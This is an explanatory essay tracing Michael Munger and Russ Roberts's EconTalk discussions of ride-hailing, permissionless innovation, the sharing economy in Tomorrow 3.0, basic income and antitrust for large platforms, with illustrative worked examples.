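# Michael Munger and Russ Roberts on technology and AI: the EconTalk conversations, 2014 to 2026

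## Ride-hailing and the freedom to innovate, 2014 to 2017

Michael Munger is a political economist at Duke University. Russ Roberts is an economist who has hosted EconTalk, a weekly podcast from the Library of Economics and Liberty, since 2006. EconTalk announced one 2026 episode as Munger's 52nd appearance. Munger once worked as a staff economist at the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for competition and consumer protection, according to the author's note in his essay *When It Comes to Innovating, Ask for Forgiveness, Not Permission* (2017), which the Foundation for Economic Education reprinted. He has also served as president of the Public Choice Society and edited the journal *Public Choice*. He and Roberts have discussed many subjects, including traffic jams and lobbying. From 2014 onward, many of their conversations were about technology, first ride-hailing apps, then jobs, large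 internet companies and, to a lesser extent, artificial intelligence.

### Transaction costs and rent-seeking

Munger later named his own podcast The Answer Is Transaction Costs, and the title is a fair guide to his thinking. Transaction costs are the costs of arranging an exchange, not of making the thing exchanged. The British economist Ronald Coase brought the idea into economics in 1937, when he asked why firms exist if markets coordinate work so well, and why people work under a boss instead of selling each hour's labour to the highest bidder. Coase answered that using a market has its own costs, because buyers and sellers have to find each other, agree on a price and make sure that the other side delivers. When those costs are too high, people organise the work inside a firm or go without the exchange.

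In an invented example, Ann would pay up to $20 for a lift across town. Ben has a car and would take her for $12, so a trade would leave them $8 better off in total. But they are strangers, and finding each other, haggling, and worrying about who the other person is would cost them $10 in time and trouble, so Ann stays at home. Now a company writes an app that matches them, handles the payment, and shows each of them how the other behaved on earlier trips. The time and trouble now cost only $2, the company charges $3, and Ann and Ben share the remaining $3. The company supplies neither the car nor the driver. It is a platform, a business that earns its money by making exchanges between other people cheaper.

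Letting Ben drive for money becomes a political question because the town already has taxis. Suppose there are 100 licensed taxis and 50,000 residents, and that letting him drive would cost each taxi owner $5,000 a year and save each resident $20. The residents would gain $1 million in total and the owners would lose $500,000, yet every owner has a strong reason to spend an evening at the council meeting and hardly any resident does. This reasoning comes from public choice, Munger's own field, which studies politics on the assumption that voters, politicians and officials respond to incentives much as people in markets do. Public choice scholars use the term rent-seeking for effort that people put into gaining income through political favour, such as a legal cap on the number of taxis, instead of into producing something.

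Econlib's *Scenes from the Rent-Seeking Society* (2014), a blog post from the same month as Munger's first technology episode, points out that society's loss from rent-seeking is the resources Uber and the city council use up while they fight over the rules, not the money that passes from one group to another. If Uber and its rivals could pay off the taxi owners and everyone else with a veto, the result might be efficient, at least in a static sense.

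### Uber and Airbnb, July 2014

On 7 July 2014 Munger and Roberts spent an hour discussing what people then called the sharing economy, in which owners rent out cars, rooms and other goods through platforms when they aren't using them. In *EconTalk Archives, 2014*, Roberts gave Uber, Airbnb, FlightApp and DogVacay as examples. American cities were still deciding whether such companies were legal.

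Munger gave three reasons for paying attention to these companies, and Makings (2014) recorded his words two days later in *The sharing economy*. The companies were "subversive to past rent-seeking victories" by licensing groups and others that restrict competition. They used new technology to reduce transaction costs. They also used excess capacity, the time or space in which a durable good sits unused.

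Munger considered the quarrel with the taxi trade typical of the friction that follows any innovation. He thought the matter was "a big deal" because of the technology and the old problem of idle property. Part of the genius of markets, he told Roberts, is that people can trade without detailed personal knowledge of each other. Phones extended this impersonal trade to spare rooms and private cars, and so reduced deadweight losses, the economist's term for gains that nobody collects because a worthwhile trade never takes place.

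The ranking makes sense, because a city that had abolished its taxi cap in 1990 would have ended up with more taxis, but Ann and Ben would still not have found each other. Making exchanges easier to arrange also matters well beyond taxis, for anything that lasts and spends most of its life unused. A later Econlib review of *Tomorrow 3.0*, the book that grew out of this episode, quotes a reader on the most familiar example, the private car that is parked for 23 hours a day.

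Taxi licences and app ratings are both ways to assure passengers that a stranger's car is safe. The city approves a taxi driver before the trip, while an app relies on passengers to rate the driver after each one. In a December 2014 post for Econlib, Roberts recalled that he and Munger had discussed how reputation among users could substitute for direct regulation, along with the "likely pluses and minuses of each approach". Neither method is obviously better in every respect. Ratings are cheap to collect and always up to date, but passengers can only rate what they notice. They notice a rude driver but may well miss worn brakes or a lapsed insurance policy.

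Roberts was less guarded about the regulators. In a comment on the same post, which was about the Nevada Taxicab Authority, a reader complained that Uber was a giant corporation dictating to everyone else how to behave and what to pay, and that the law should be equal for large and small firms. Roberts replied that Uber dictates nothing, since it has to compete with Lyft and whoever comes along next, whereas a Nevadan can escape the taxi regulator only by leaving the state or breaking the law. The real tragedy, he wrote, was that the regulator "serves the cab drivers rather than the riders". Roberts plainly accepted this public choice diagnosis. His reply answers the charge that Uber dictates terms, as long as Uber has serious rivals, but it doesn't address the demand for equal rules, which matters to a taxi owner who pays for inspections that a competitor can skip.

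Munger and Roberts also discussed surge pricing, Uber's practice of raising fares when many people want rides at once. Munger gave the example of a blizzard in New York, when someone at home might go out to drive a stranger two miles for $140 but would stay in if fares were fixed. He said a $7 taxi fare doesn't help a passenger who can't get a taxi. Makings noted that, the day after the episode came out, Uber agreed to cap its New York prices during emergencies. By Munger's argument, the cap would leave more people without rides. How many more depends on how many extra drivers higher fares would bring out in a storm. If the streets are impassable, higher fares bring out very few extra cars and mainly determine which passengers get the ones already there.

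Munger acknowledged that some people lose when the new firms arrive. He called this "collateral damage", since these people had invested in good faith in assets whose value the political process had promised to protect. He added that it has always been that way. According to Euvoluntary Exchange's *Michael Munger on the Sharing Economy* (2014), he and Roberts discussed this as the transitional gains trap, a name given to it by the economist Gordon Tullock, one of the founders of public choice.

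To see how the trap works, suppose a cap on taxis lets the holder of each medallion, the transferable licence for one cab, earn an extra $50,000 a year. At an interest rate of 5%, a buyer will pay about $1 million for that income. Whoever held the medallion when the city imposed the cap gains that $1 million. The next owner has paid full price and earns only an ordinary return. If the city then lifts the cap, the second owner loses $1 million without ever having had a windfall. So the cap no longer enriches many people, but ending it would ruin some, and they will fight hard to keep it. Tullock advised against setting such traps. The Euvoluntary Exchange post observed that this is little help to a city that set one decades ago, and left open whether taxpayers should bail out people who had paid $1 million for a medallion.

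Events that summer bore this out. Milwaukee's Common Council voted unanimously in July to abolish its cap on taxi licences and require only basic standards of insurance, health and safety (Roberts 2014). Cab drivers sued under the Takings Clause, the part of the US Constitution that requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In Seattle, the council repealed its limit on the number of ride-hailing drivers on the day of the episode. Makings reported that the mayor's compromise would introduce licensing and insurance requirements for those drivers and turn existing taxi licences into a property right similar to a medallion. Seattle was proposing to placate the taxi trade by giving it the kind of asset Tullock had warned about. Munger may have been right that the technology mattered more in the long run, but the friction he passed over quickly was shaping the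 rules for using it.

### The driverless car forecast

According to Roberts's published description, the episode ended with a discussion of what Uber combined with driverless cars might do to the automobile industry and to cities. The idea follows from the rest of the episode. A driver's time is a large part of the price of a ride. Without a driver, a hired car may become cheap enough that owning a car and parking it for 23 hours a day looks like a poor bargain. Fewer people would then buy cars, and cities could use their parking space for other things.

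Twelve years later, driverless taxis are an ordinary commercial service. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, sells rides in cars with nobody at the wheel, though only in parts of several American cities. In its own studies, Waymo has found that its cars get into fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do.

Driverless taxis now exist, but the transformation Munger and Roberts forecast has not happened so far. The taxis still do a very small share of American driving, and most American households still own a car. They also did not develop quite as the two men had pictured. Uber began by matching strangers, which is where Munger's theory puts the value, while Waymo began with the driving and added the ride service later.

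California's permit rules for driverless cars also point to a difference between the two halves of the 2014 conversation. Anyone who wants to run a driverless taxi there needs the state's consent first, whereas a person with a spare room could list it on Airbnb in an afternoon and let the city object later. In 2017, Munger raised the question on the show of whether innovators should have to ask permission before they start.

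### Permissionless innovation, October 2017

In the essay that FEE reprinted on 19 October 2017, Munger called permissionless innovation the most important concept in political economy. He defined it as "a strong presumption in favor of allowing experimentation" with new technologies and the business platforms that use them. To explain why the idea is so powerful, he referred readers to the policy writer Adam Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation*. On 30 October, EconTalk released an episode in which, according to its description, Munger defended the claim.

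Roberts began by telling Munger that the answer had really surprised him. *Munger on Permissionless Innovation* (2018), a post on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk, records the exchange. Munger replied that if Roberts had asked about economics, he would have said opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a person gives up by choosing something. The opportunity cost of Ben's hour at the wheel is the value of whatever else he would have done with it, and prices are useful because they measure these costs across a whole economy. But the puzzle in political economy, for Munger, is why some nations grow and prosper while others "bump along near the bottom". Opportunity cost helps people choose well among the alternatives they can see, but growth over generations depends largely on alternatives that nobody has thought of yet.

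The argument continues that nobody can tell in advance which new ideas will matter, so the only way to find out is to try many of them. Every requirement to ask permission reduces the number of trials and changes which ideas are tried. Munger named two kinds of permission.

One obstacle to innovation is the need for government permission, and Munger argued that honest government is not enough to remove it. Even a country with the rule of law may require an innovator to fill out forms and satisfy a panel of experts. He asked Roberts to suppose that in 1979 or 1980 someone had asked computer experts whether society should spend its resources on personal computers. All of them, he said, would have said no, because "Politics works at the median, and experts are inherently conservative." His essay adds that subsidies can do similar harm, because officials who fund the technologies that look promising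 are also picking winners.

The other kind of permission comes from competitors. Requiring it sounds absurd, since most innovations harm a competitor by definition, but Munger was amazed by how often some version of the requirement exists. His main example in the essay is the Bell telephone network, which for decades refused to connect any phone it had not licensed, saying that other phones might be unsafe. According to Munger, this stopped progress at the rotary phone on a wire. Fred Smith, who had received a C at Yale for the idea behind FedEx, founded the company with the US Postal Service as both its regulator and its competitor. FedEx was able to operate because of an exemption for "extremely urgent" letters.

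These are good stories, but they are all about successes. Munger does not count the experiments that failed or did damage, and he does not compare countries that require permission with countries that do not, which a claim about the wealth of nations would seem to need. The computer experts' verdict is his own guess at what they would have said. The internet, which he praises as a place where almost anyone can try almost anything without permission, grew out of a network that the US Defense Department paid for. Acquisition Talk, writing from inside the defence world, was sympathetic to Munger's view and agreed that a new weapon has to get past both experts and established programmes, each with something close to a veto. But it also asked how the public can hold officials to account if they may innovate without permission and no market exists to punish their mistakes.

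To explain how order can arise when nobody has to ask permission, Munger cited the German poet Friedrich Schiller, who in 1793 described an English country dance as the best image he knew of a beautiful society. Someone watching from the balcony sees couples criss-crossing and constantly changing direction. Everyone seems to follow his own lead, yet the dancers never collide, because each has left a spot by the time the next one gets there. Munger's modern equivalent was Twitter, whose founders did not know at first what it was for. Its users worked that out by playing with it.

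Knowledge Problem, an economics blog, used the image to explain that although somebody designed the steps of the dance, just as people write laws, nobody designed or could have designed the pattern on the floor on a given evening. That pattern comes from dancers who want only to enjoy themselves and keep out of each other's way. Roberts quoted the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, who held that the order of a society comes from what people do but is "not the execution of any human design". The blog then extended Schiller's image, arguing that Britain would never have taken up the waltz if the authorities or the established dancers had been able to forbid unfamiliar forms.

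In the dance, though, everyone has learned the same steps, and a collision only bruises a foot. The main objection to permissionless innovation is that some harms are much worse, and some cannot be undone. Trial and error works well when the errors are small and people can correct them. If a courier company has a bad plan, it goes bankrupt and its customers use another one. The harm from a drug that causes birth defects, or a germ that escapes from a laboratory, cannot be corrected this way, so requiring permission beforehand may be the only control. A presumption in favour of going ahead also puts the burden of proof on the people who fear the harm, when they have the least evidence. Roberts's listeners had already heard the extreme version of this objection on 1 December 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom told him that machines far more intelligent than people would threaten human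 existence unless people acted in advance to reduce the risk.

Munger's essay does not reply to this. Its wording leaves some room, since even a strong presumption can give way to evidence, but he does not say how much evidence it would take or who would judge it. The Bell case, in which a company used a safety argument to keep its rivals out, shows why he is suspicious of such arguments. It is a reason to examine them closely, but it does not make them false.

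The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave a better answer in *Searching for Safety*, which is on the reading list for an episode of The Answer Is Transaction Costs. He argued that societies become safer mostly by trying things and learning from what goes wrong, and that requiring proof of harmlessness before any trial keeps the old dangers in place. Waymo's crash studies lend this some support, because if they hold up, every year of delay in allowing such cars on the road leads to injuries that could have been avoided. But driverless cars are a favourable case for Wildavsky, since each crash is limited and engineers can study it and change the software. His argument assumes that people survive to learn from their mistakes, so it cannot meet Bostrom's worry, which is why the dispute over permission returns in a harder form with artificial intelligence. Munger held to the concept, and in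 the conclusion of a later book on the sharing economy he headed one part "The general answer: permissionless innovation".

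## Tomorrow 3.0 and the future of work, 2017 to 2018

On 29 October 2018, a year after defending permissionless innovation on EconTalk, Munger returned for a 70-minute episode on his book *Tomorrow 3.0: Transaction Costs and the Sharing Economy*, which Cambridge University Press had published in March. He makes a much bigger claim in the book than he did in his 2014 episode with Roberts. He thinks software that makes exchanges cheaper will change daily life as much as farming and the factory did. According to the description of EconTalk's *Michael Munger on Sharing, Transaction Costs, and Tomorrow 3.0* (2018), he expected sharing to spread from rides and rooms to a wide array of everyday items. If he is right, factories will make fewer goods and fewer people may have jobs. He and Roberts had already argued in January 2017 about one possible response, a basic income guarantee, which is a regular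 payment to every adult.

### Why people own things

In Burrus and Powell's podcast interview *Tomorrow 3.0* (2018), Munger used a power drill to explain why people own things. He said that he wants two holes in a wall and has no wish to own a drill, but until now the cheapest way to get the holes has been to buy a drill and keep it in a closet. He drew on economists of the Austrian school, who held that people buy durable goods for the services they provide over the years. If people could rent the same services more cheaply, they would have much less reason to own.

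Renting is often more trouble than it is worth, and Munger divides the trouble, or transaction costs, into three parts. Triangulation means that the two sides find each other and locate the product. Transfer means agreeing on a price, paying and delivering. Trust means that each side is confident the other will keep the agreement and won't rob them. Munger admitted that transaction costs are hard to define, and added that Coase had always refused to try.

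Businesses made money by reducing these costs long before the internet. Munger's example is the Sears catalogue arriving at a house in rural Missouri in 1890. The family could find many goods in one place, which solved the problem of triangulation. They posted a cheque and Sears delivered the goods, which solved the problem of transfer. Because Sears handled both the payment and the delivery, it was hard for anyone to cheat. jfhawkin (2018), a transport researcher who wrote about the EconTalk episode, saw the catalogue as a predecessor of Amazon.

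Sears was a middleman, and people tend to resent middlemen for taking a cut without improving the product. Munger answers that middlemen sell information, and that software can now do much of their work. The publisher's summary of his *Tomorrow 3.0* exaggerates when it says that entrepreneurs can sell reductions in transaction costs "for the first time", instead of cheaper products. Sears was selling such reductions in 1890 and, by Munger's account, so was the market in Aleppo 4,000 years ago. Phones, the internet and apps have made the service far cheaper and changed who can use it. Sears sold to households, whereas an app can connect a household that has an idle drill with one that needs it.

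The Waiter's Pad's *Michael Munger* (2018), a blog post that draws on the EconTalk episode and on Munger's talks at Duke, records his view that the best opportunities for rental are goods that sit idle much of the time and have high but reducible transaction costs. Munger expected most of the profit to come from goods between toothbrushes, which nobody will rent, and cars, which plenty of people already rent.

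### The arithmetic of renting a drill

Reason's *Will the Future Have No Work or Just Less Work?* retells a scene from the book in which someone assembling a bookcase orders a drill by phone, receives it a few minutes later, drives the screws and sends it back. This takes 10 minutes and costs $2.50. Munger told Burrus and Powell that Americans own 110 million power drills, and that half run for 30 minutes or less before their owners get rid of them.

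Munger's figures are $2.50 and 10 minutes per rental, and the other numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a drill costs $60 and takes up closet space worth $3 a year. Owning it for ten years costs $90, or $9 per job if the owner uses it for ten small jobs. If the same person values an hour at $20, ten minutes are worth $3.33, so each rental costs $5.83 in money and time. Renting for all ten jobs costs about $58, or about $32 less than owning the drill.

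Renting loses its advantage once the trouble of each rental is worth more than $6.50, the difference between $9 and $2.50. At $20 an hour, that is about 20 minutes. Renting from a shop that charges $2.50 but is an hour's round trip away would cost this person $225 in rental charges and time over the ten jobs, so buying the drill is sensible. In general, if owning costs C in total, there are n jobs to do and the rental price is p, renting pays only while the trouble of each rental is worth less than C/n − p.

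The result is sensitive to small changes. For someone with 20 jobs to do instead of ten, owning the drill costs only $4.50 a job, which is less than the 10-minute rental. Owning is also cheaper for someone with ten jobs who can keep a $30 drill on an otherwise empty garage shelf, because it costs only $3 a job. Renting therefore makes most sense for people who are short of space. Munger and Roberts discussed how homes could shrink if people didn't have to store so much in them. jfhawkin found this the most striking idea in the episode. According to the notes to *Episode #190*, another 2018 podcast interview about the book, American self-storage holds 15 billion cubic feet of stuff.

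A company also has to be able to offer the drill for $2.50. Munger imagined a sturdy commercial model that three customers use each day, one after another, until it wears out after about six months. If the drill costs $200 and does 540 jobs, each job uses up 37 cents of its value. The remaining $2.13 has to cover two trips and everything else. At $20 an hour, $2.13 pays for about six minutes of a courier's time, so the price looks impossible as long as a person makes the deliveries. On EconTalk, Munger suggested that driverless vehicles could carry rented equipment from house to house. jfhawkin wondered how this would affect traffic, but noted that a central provider, unlike shoppers driving to a store, could plan its routes and carry many items in one vehicle.

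Sharing is also difficult when people want the same thing at the same time. Munger argued that every suburban house has its own bad lawnmower, which its owner uses for 45 minutes a week, only because sharing one is difficult. But neighbours want to mow on the same dry Saturday, so the nearest mower an app can find may already be in use.

Powell asked whether drills would stop improving if companies sold fewer of them. Munger expected them to keep improving. He said manufacturers who sell to occasional users compete mainly on price, while a rental company would care about how long a drill lasts. He conceded that mass production of cheap drills would suffer and said good riddance to them. People with an empty garage shelf would be worse off, because buying a cheap drill was the better deal for them.

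### Uber against Amazon

Munger called Uber a delivery company because he expected rented goods to travel from house to house. The Waiter's Pad quotes him as saying that "right now it happens that it mostly delivers human butts". He saw Uber as equipped to deliver things people rent and Amazon as equipped to deliver things they buy. He thought the outcome of their competition would determine much of the future economy. According to *Episode #190*, he considered Uber a greater threat to Amazon than to taxis.

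A sale takes one trip from a warehouse to a customer, who can often wait a day. A rental takes a trip out and another back, with an inspection in between, and the customer may want the item for only an hour. Cars already moving around a city are better suited to rentals than distant warehouses are. The Waiter's Pad suggested that Amazon and Uber might not compete, with Amazon dominating ownership and Uber dominating rentals.

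Munger's argument is weaker here than it first appears, because software also makes buying easier. If Amazon can deliver a cheap drill tomorrow, owning one is cheaper and less trouble than it was when the buyer had to drive to a shop. Falling transaction costs favour renting only if they fall faster for rentals than for sales. A rental company has to solve triangulation, transfer and trust every time it rents out a drill, whereas Amazon has to solve them only once, when it sells the drill.

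Munger was right that Uber's drivers could carry much more than passengers, and Uber did become a large delivery business. But most of what it delivers is restaurant meals and groceries, so the growth came from goods people buy rather than goods they rent and return.

Renting heavy machinery comes closer to what Munger had in mind. In *Parts is (Not) Parts*, a December 2025 episode of his podcast The Answer Is Transaction Costs, he looked at SmartEquip, a platform that makes it easier to get parts and service for such machines and so keeps them working. This fits his theory well, since an idle excavator wastes a great deal of money. But contractors were renting excavators long before smartphones, and they are professionals who know what a day's delay costs them. A household that needs to drill two holes is in a very different position. Households can rent party dresses and carpet cleaners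 in 2026, but they could in 2018 too. Munger also allowed plenty of time for the change, predicting in the book that ownership would seem "quaint and archaic" by the end of this century.

### Liberty and the security of owning

The economist Arnold Kling admired the book but saw a political danger in its forecast. In his 2018 review for Econlib, he imagined corporations owning most homes and cars, with households owning them only indirectly, perhaps through shares. He worried that people who rent everything might be less vigilant in defending their liberty, and that they would depend on others who could deny them shelter or transport.

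Kling then gave a hopeful answer to his own question. He argued that people have become more dependent on strangers ever since they took up farming, so far without losing their liberty. Private institutions and norms have developed alongside this dependence, as payment systems did when people moved from cash to cheques, credit cards and phone apps. A society of renters might need more rules, but he expected most of them to come from competition and cooperation among private organisations, with no increase in government coercion.

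Kling's optimistic answer works only if people can take their business elsewhere, and Munger was not sure that such competition would survive. A tenant with a bad landlord is reasonably safe if a hundred other landlords will have him, but much less safe if they all rely on the same platform and it has closed his account. Munger told Burrus and Powell that a better rival to Airbnb might attract nobody, because hosts and guests have already built up their reputations on Airbnb. He called this the best objection to his vision and said it "could be a catastrophe".

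A reader who commented on Kling's post *Mike Munger on non-ownership* argued more modestly that owners pay partly for security, and that its value varies by person and place. Many New Yorkers do better taking taxis than owning a second car, while few people in Los Angeles would. On this view, a car that sits parked for most of the day is still useful, because its owner knows it will be there in an emergency.

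### Fewer goods and fewer jobs

In the illustrative figures above, one rental drill does 540 jobs before it wears out, as many as 54 household drills do in ten years. Even if the rental drill costs three times as much as a household drill, drill factories lose most of their sales. Munger accepted this consequence. In a passage that Econlib quotes from the book, he predicts that very few people under 30 will have driving licences or jobs by the end of the century.

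The prediction doesn't follow from the drill example alone. Households that spend less on drills will spend the savings on something else, which other people will have to produce. Munger, Burrus and Powell discussed the standard example, the cash machine, which looked certain to put bank clerks out of work. Each branch needed fewer staff, so banks could afford to open more branches. The number of branches nearly doubled, and employment rose.

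But he doubted this would happen everywhere. When Seattle raised its minimum wage above $13 an hour, he said, fast-food restaurants had a reason to turn the cash register around and let customers press the buttons. He saw no reason to expect new jobs elsewhere in the business to make up for the ones lost. He thought accountants and doctors were exposed too, since a physician's assistant with a good expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules) could probably diagnose many minor conditions better than a doctor. The Waiter's Pad reports his general formula that software does to service jobs what robots do to production jobs. This claim is about automation, which reduces the number of people needed to make things or serve customers. The claim about shared drills was that sharing reduces the number of things people have to make. Munger ran the two together, but his forecast depends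 more on automation.

He also had a hopeful version, in which people go back to earning a living from several sources, as most did before jobs became normal some 200 years ago. Someone might make pickles or cheese at home, sell them through a website and have Uber deliver them. Renting would make life cheaper, so a small income would go further. Munger suggested that people could even live partly on renting out a drill. This conflicts with his own premise, because if one drill can serve 54 households, 53 of them have nothing to rent out, and competition will push the owner's share of each $2.50 towards the 37 cents of wear.

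Munger did not choose between the two versions, telling Burrus and Powell that he was "trying to have it both ways" because professors are bad at prediction. But he took the darker one seriously. He recalled that the cities of Europe were literally on fire when Marx and Engels published *The Communist Manifesto* in 1848, and he ended the book with a case for a basic income.

### The basic income guarantee, January 2017

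Munger and Roberts had already spent an hour on that proposal in EconTalk's *Michael Munger on the Basic Income Guarantee* (2017), released on 16 January. The episode's description defines the guarantee as an annual sum, enough to subsist on, for every American adult. Hicsum Musings' *Thinking BIG* (2017), a listener's summary, gives Munger's figure as $15,000 a year. The government would pay it through the tax system, much as it pays the Earned Income Tax Credit, a wage supplement for low earners. The payment would replace programmes such as food stamps, cash welfare and public housing. A listener who commented on Kling's blog remembered Munger leaving health care out of the plan.

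According to Econlib (2017), Munger's main grounds were efficiency and transparency. The United States spends a great deal on income support for poor people, but through many separate programmes with their own rules and offices. In an article for the Independent Institute, Munger argued that a single payment would cost taxpayers less, give people more money and leave recipients freer to run their own lives. Taxpayers can spend less while recipients get more only if somebody else gets less. The obvious candidates are the officials who run the present programmes and the better-off people who benefit from existing subsidies.

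Automation was a second reason. Hicsum Musings reports that Munger worried about people who lose their work through no fault of their own, such as truck and taxi drivers after self-driving cars arrive, and that he thought artificial intelligence might make jobs scarce. The blogger found this convincing but recalled that telephone operators, farmhands and human "computers" had all lost their work to machines without causing mass unemployment. The efficiency argument doesn't depend on whether jobs become scarce, because if the present system is wasteful, it is wasteful at full employment too.

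Roberts's first objection was that a negative income tax would be better. Under such a tax, people below a certain income receive money from the tax office and people above it pay. Kling, in *Mike Munger and Russ Roberts on the Basic Income Grant*, found this objection frustrating because the two schemes can be the same. With Munger's $15,000 grant and a flat tax of 25%, a rate Kling thought acceptable, a person who earns nothing ends up with $15,000. Someone who earns $30,000 owes $7,500 in tax, for a net gain of $7,500. At $60,000 the grant and the tax cancel out, and at $100,000 the person pays a net $10,000. A negative income tax with the same break-even point and rate produces the same results. Munger's article in fact proposed a negative income tax as the way to deliver the guarantee.

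They also disagreed about what the guarantee would do to the size of government. Paying $15,000 to each of about 250 million adults would cost roughly $3.75 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government spent in 2017. Recorded spending would be far smaller if the tax office sent out only the balance after tax, although each person would have the same money either way. The harder question is whether voters would let the guarantee replace other programmes. Several of Kling's readers doubted that voters would let people go hungry after wasting their grant, and expected the guarantee to be added to the existing programmes. Munger's own field supports their view, since every programme he wanted to close has beneficiaries and staff with a strong reason to defend it.

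The two men also differed on where the guarantee would most discourage work. Present programmes reduce their benefits as a family earns more, and Kling pointed out that the reductions add up. If an extra $100 of wages costs a family $30 in food aid, $35 in housing aid and $35 in taxes and other benefits (invented figures), the family gains nothing by earning it. Roberts treated this as a minor problem, and Kling disagreed. Roberts also raised the possibility that higher taxes make some people work more to recover lost income, which surprised one of Kling's readers. That does happen, but the grant gives its recipients a reason to work less. These two effects largely offset each other across the population, which leaves the lower reward for each extra hour to discourage work.

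The guarantee would be even harder to fund in the economy Munger described a year later, and he agreed when Powell raised this in 2018. Neighbours who lend each other tools through a tool library exchange no money, so the state has no sale to tax, and people without jobs pay little income tax. A basic income needs a great deal of revenue, and Munger did not say where it would come from.

The 2017 episode ended with Munger's claim that "Jobs are overrated", and Roberts seemed to agree. Econlib liked the idea of people answering "What do you do?" with gardening or time with their children. A reader replied that the answer would be drinking beer and playing video games. Munger did not dismiss the worry. In *Tomorrow 3.0* he wrote that people need an identity more than they need a job, and when he spoke to Burrus and Powell he still thought it was an open question what could replace work as a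 source of meaning.

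## Large platforms, online teaching and the limits of algorithms, 2020 to 2022

On 17 August 2020, while American universities were deciding whether to reopen their campuses, EconTalk's *Michael Munger on the Future of Higher Education* (2020) asked whether the pandemic might push them to experiment. Munger thought the top universities could come through the uncertainty and thrive. He expected second-tier ones to find it harder, because they were already facing competition from online classes and a shrinking pool of applicants ready to pay high fees before the pandemic.

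In *To Manage Platforms, We Must Abandon the Idea of “Perfect” Competition* (2025), Munger borrows a distinction between forklifts and microphones that the economist Ed Leamer drew on EconTalk in 2007. A forklift makes a worker more productive, but moving twice as many crates still takes about twice as many forklifts and drivers. With a microphone and an internet connection, a singer can reach a million people for little more than it costs to reach ten. Online teaching extends a lecturer's reach in the same way, so a middling college has to compete with the best lecturers anywhere. Top universities are less threatened, partly because they also sell a famous degree and the company of other strong students, which a recording can't supply.

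Selective universities have since attracted record numbers of applications, while dozens of small colleges have closed or merged. Munger expected roughly this, though online classes may not be the main reason, because most undergraduates went back to classrooms when they could. Roberts soon became president of Shalem College, a small college in Jerusalem.

### What counts as harm

A platform that already matches a million buyers and sellers can, like a microphone, reach one more person for almost nothing, and each new review makes the service more useful to everyone else. On 25 April 2022 Munger returned to EconTalk to discuss whether Google, Amazon and Facebook are dangerous or too powerful. He had set out his position the year before in a short book, *The Sharing Economy: Its Pitfalls and Promises* (2021), and he developed it further in the 2025 paper.

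In *Two Bakers Walk Into A Cartel*, an episode of his own podcast, Munger explains how antitrust law, the law against monopolies and price-fixing, came about. The only two bakers in a small town agree to charge $5 a loaf. But one soon cuts the price to $4.50, and the other then cuts to $4.25. For centuries English and American courts refused to enforce such agreements, so neither baker could sue. In this case, high transaction costs protected the public. In the late nineteenth century, large American firms got around this by handing their shares to a single board of trustees, which set one price for all of them. They called the arrangement a trust, and Congress banned it in the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890.

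Munger thinks a monopolist does harm when it uses its market power to restrict output and raise prices, leaving consumers worse off. He doesn't count losses to rivals as harm, because competition is supposed to let better or cheaper firms drive others out of business. American courts have taken broadly this view since the late 1970s, under the consumer welfare standard. A merger can meet that standard even if it leaves buyers with fewer choices, as long as the remaining choices are better or cheaper.

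His opponents call themselves neo-Brandeisians, after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who distrusted big business. They want the law to disperse private power as well as keep prices low. Lina Khan, the best known of them, chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at the time of the 2022 episode. She had been a guest on *The Populists* (2018), an episode of the University of Chicago podcast Capitalisn't. According to that episode, the movement believes antitrust enforcement should be broader and not rely on consumer welfare alone. For example, a railroad with the only line to market could ruin a farmer by refusing to carry his grain, even if the price of bread stayed the same.

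A test based on prices is hard to apply to Facebook, which charges its users nothing. Munger regards every platform as a monopoly within its own boundaries. Facebook has a monopoly of Facebook, just as the *New York Times* has a monopoly of the *New York Times*, and he sees no harm in either. But users give Facebook their attention and personal data, and a company without serious rivals could demand more of both or let its service get worse. The consumer welfare standard covers quality in principle, though quality is much harder to measure than price. Munger conceded part of this in 2021, when he wrote that antitrust ideas based on monopoly pricing may miss larger effects of size.

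### Can rivals get in?

Munger answers most worries about large firms by saying that they attract large challengers. Critics once feared that Walmart would close every shop on main street and then raise its prices. Munger says that its prices kept falling in real terms, and that Amazon then grew from an online bookseller into a large competitor.

He admits that platforms are harder to challenge than shops, for the reason he gave about Airbnb in 2018. The older service already has reviews, and a passenger who is afraid of being robbed won't try a new ride-hailing app without them, however cheap it is.

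In 2021 he went further and wrote that the usual threat of rivals entering or users leaving was "not credible" on social media. Yet the 2025 paper relies on that threat, provided the newcomers have "deep pockets". TikTok's rise supports the later view and also shows how much money a challenger may need, since its Chinese owner, ByteDance, spent heavily to win users from Facebook and YouTube.

### When the referee is also a player

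In one part of the 2021 book, Munger compares the state to a referee who also plays in the game. American private pilots could share the cost of a flight with a stranger who answered a notice on an airport board. The company Flytenow did the same matching online, with verified identities, and the Federal Aviation Administration stopped it. One of Flytenow's founders blamed lobbying by airlines and charter firms. Britain allowed a similar service, Wingly, which had signed up more than 3,000 private pilots there.

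A marketplace that sells its own goods sets the rules and also competes under them. Sears, for example, made some of the products in its catalogue and bought others under contract, but many came from outside makers who paid for space on its pages. Amazon works in much the same way.

Suppose Carla designs a garlic press that costs $6 to make and sells it on a large marketplace for $12. The marketplace takes a 15% commission, or $1.80, which leaves her $4.20. At 10,000 sales a year, she makes $42,000. (All the figures are invented.)

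The marketplace can see how well the press sells. It orders a copy from a factory, also at $6, and charges $10. Carla has to match the price, and her profit falls to $2.50 a press. Buyers save $2 each. This is competition at its best by Munger's test, and the history of Sears supports his view, since its own brands, Craftsman and Kenmore, became famous for good quality at a low price.

But the marketplace also decides which press shoppers see first. It earns $4 when someone buys its own press and $1.50 in commission when someone buys Carla's. Each customer it steers away from her earns it another $2.50 and costs her the same amount. If the presses are identical and both sell for $10, the steering costs buyers nothing. Khan would still object to it, but Munger would have no reason to under his standard.

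Now suppose Carla gives up and the marketplace raises its price to $13. Buyers are paying more than they did at the start, so this counts as harm under Munger's standard too. He would look for a rival to correct it. Suppose another marketplace sells a press for $10, and a typical buyer would pay $2 to avoid the trouble of using an unfamiliar site. The first marketplace can then charge up to $12, the rival's price plus the trouble of switching, before it loses many customers. Competition would bring the price back to what buyers paid Carla.

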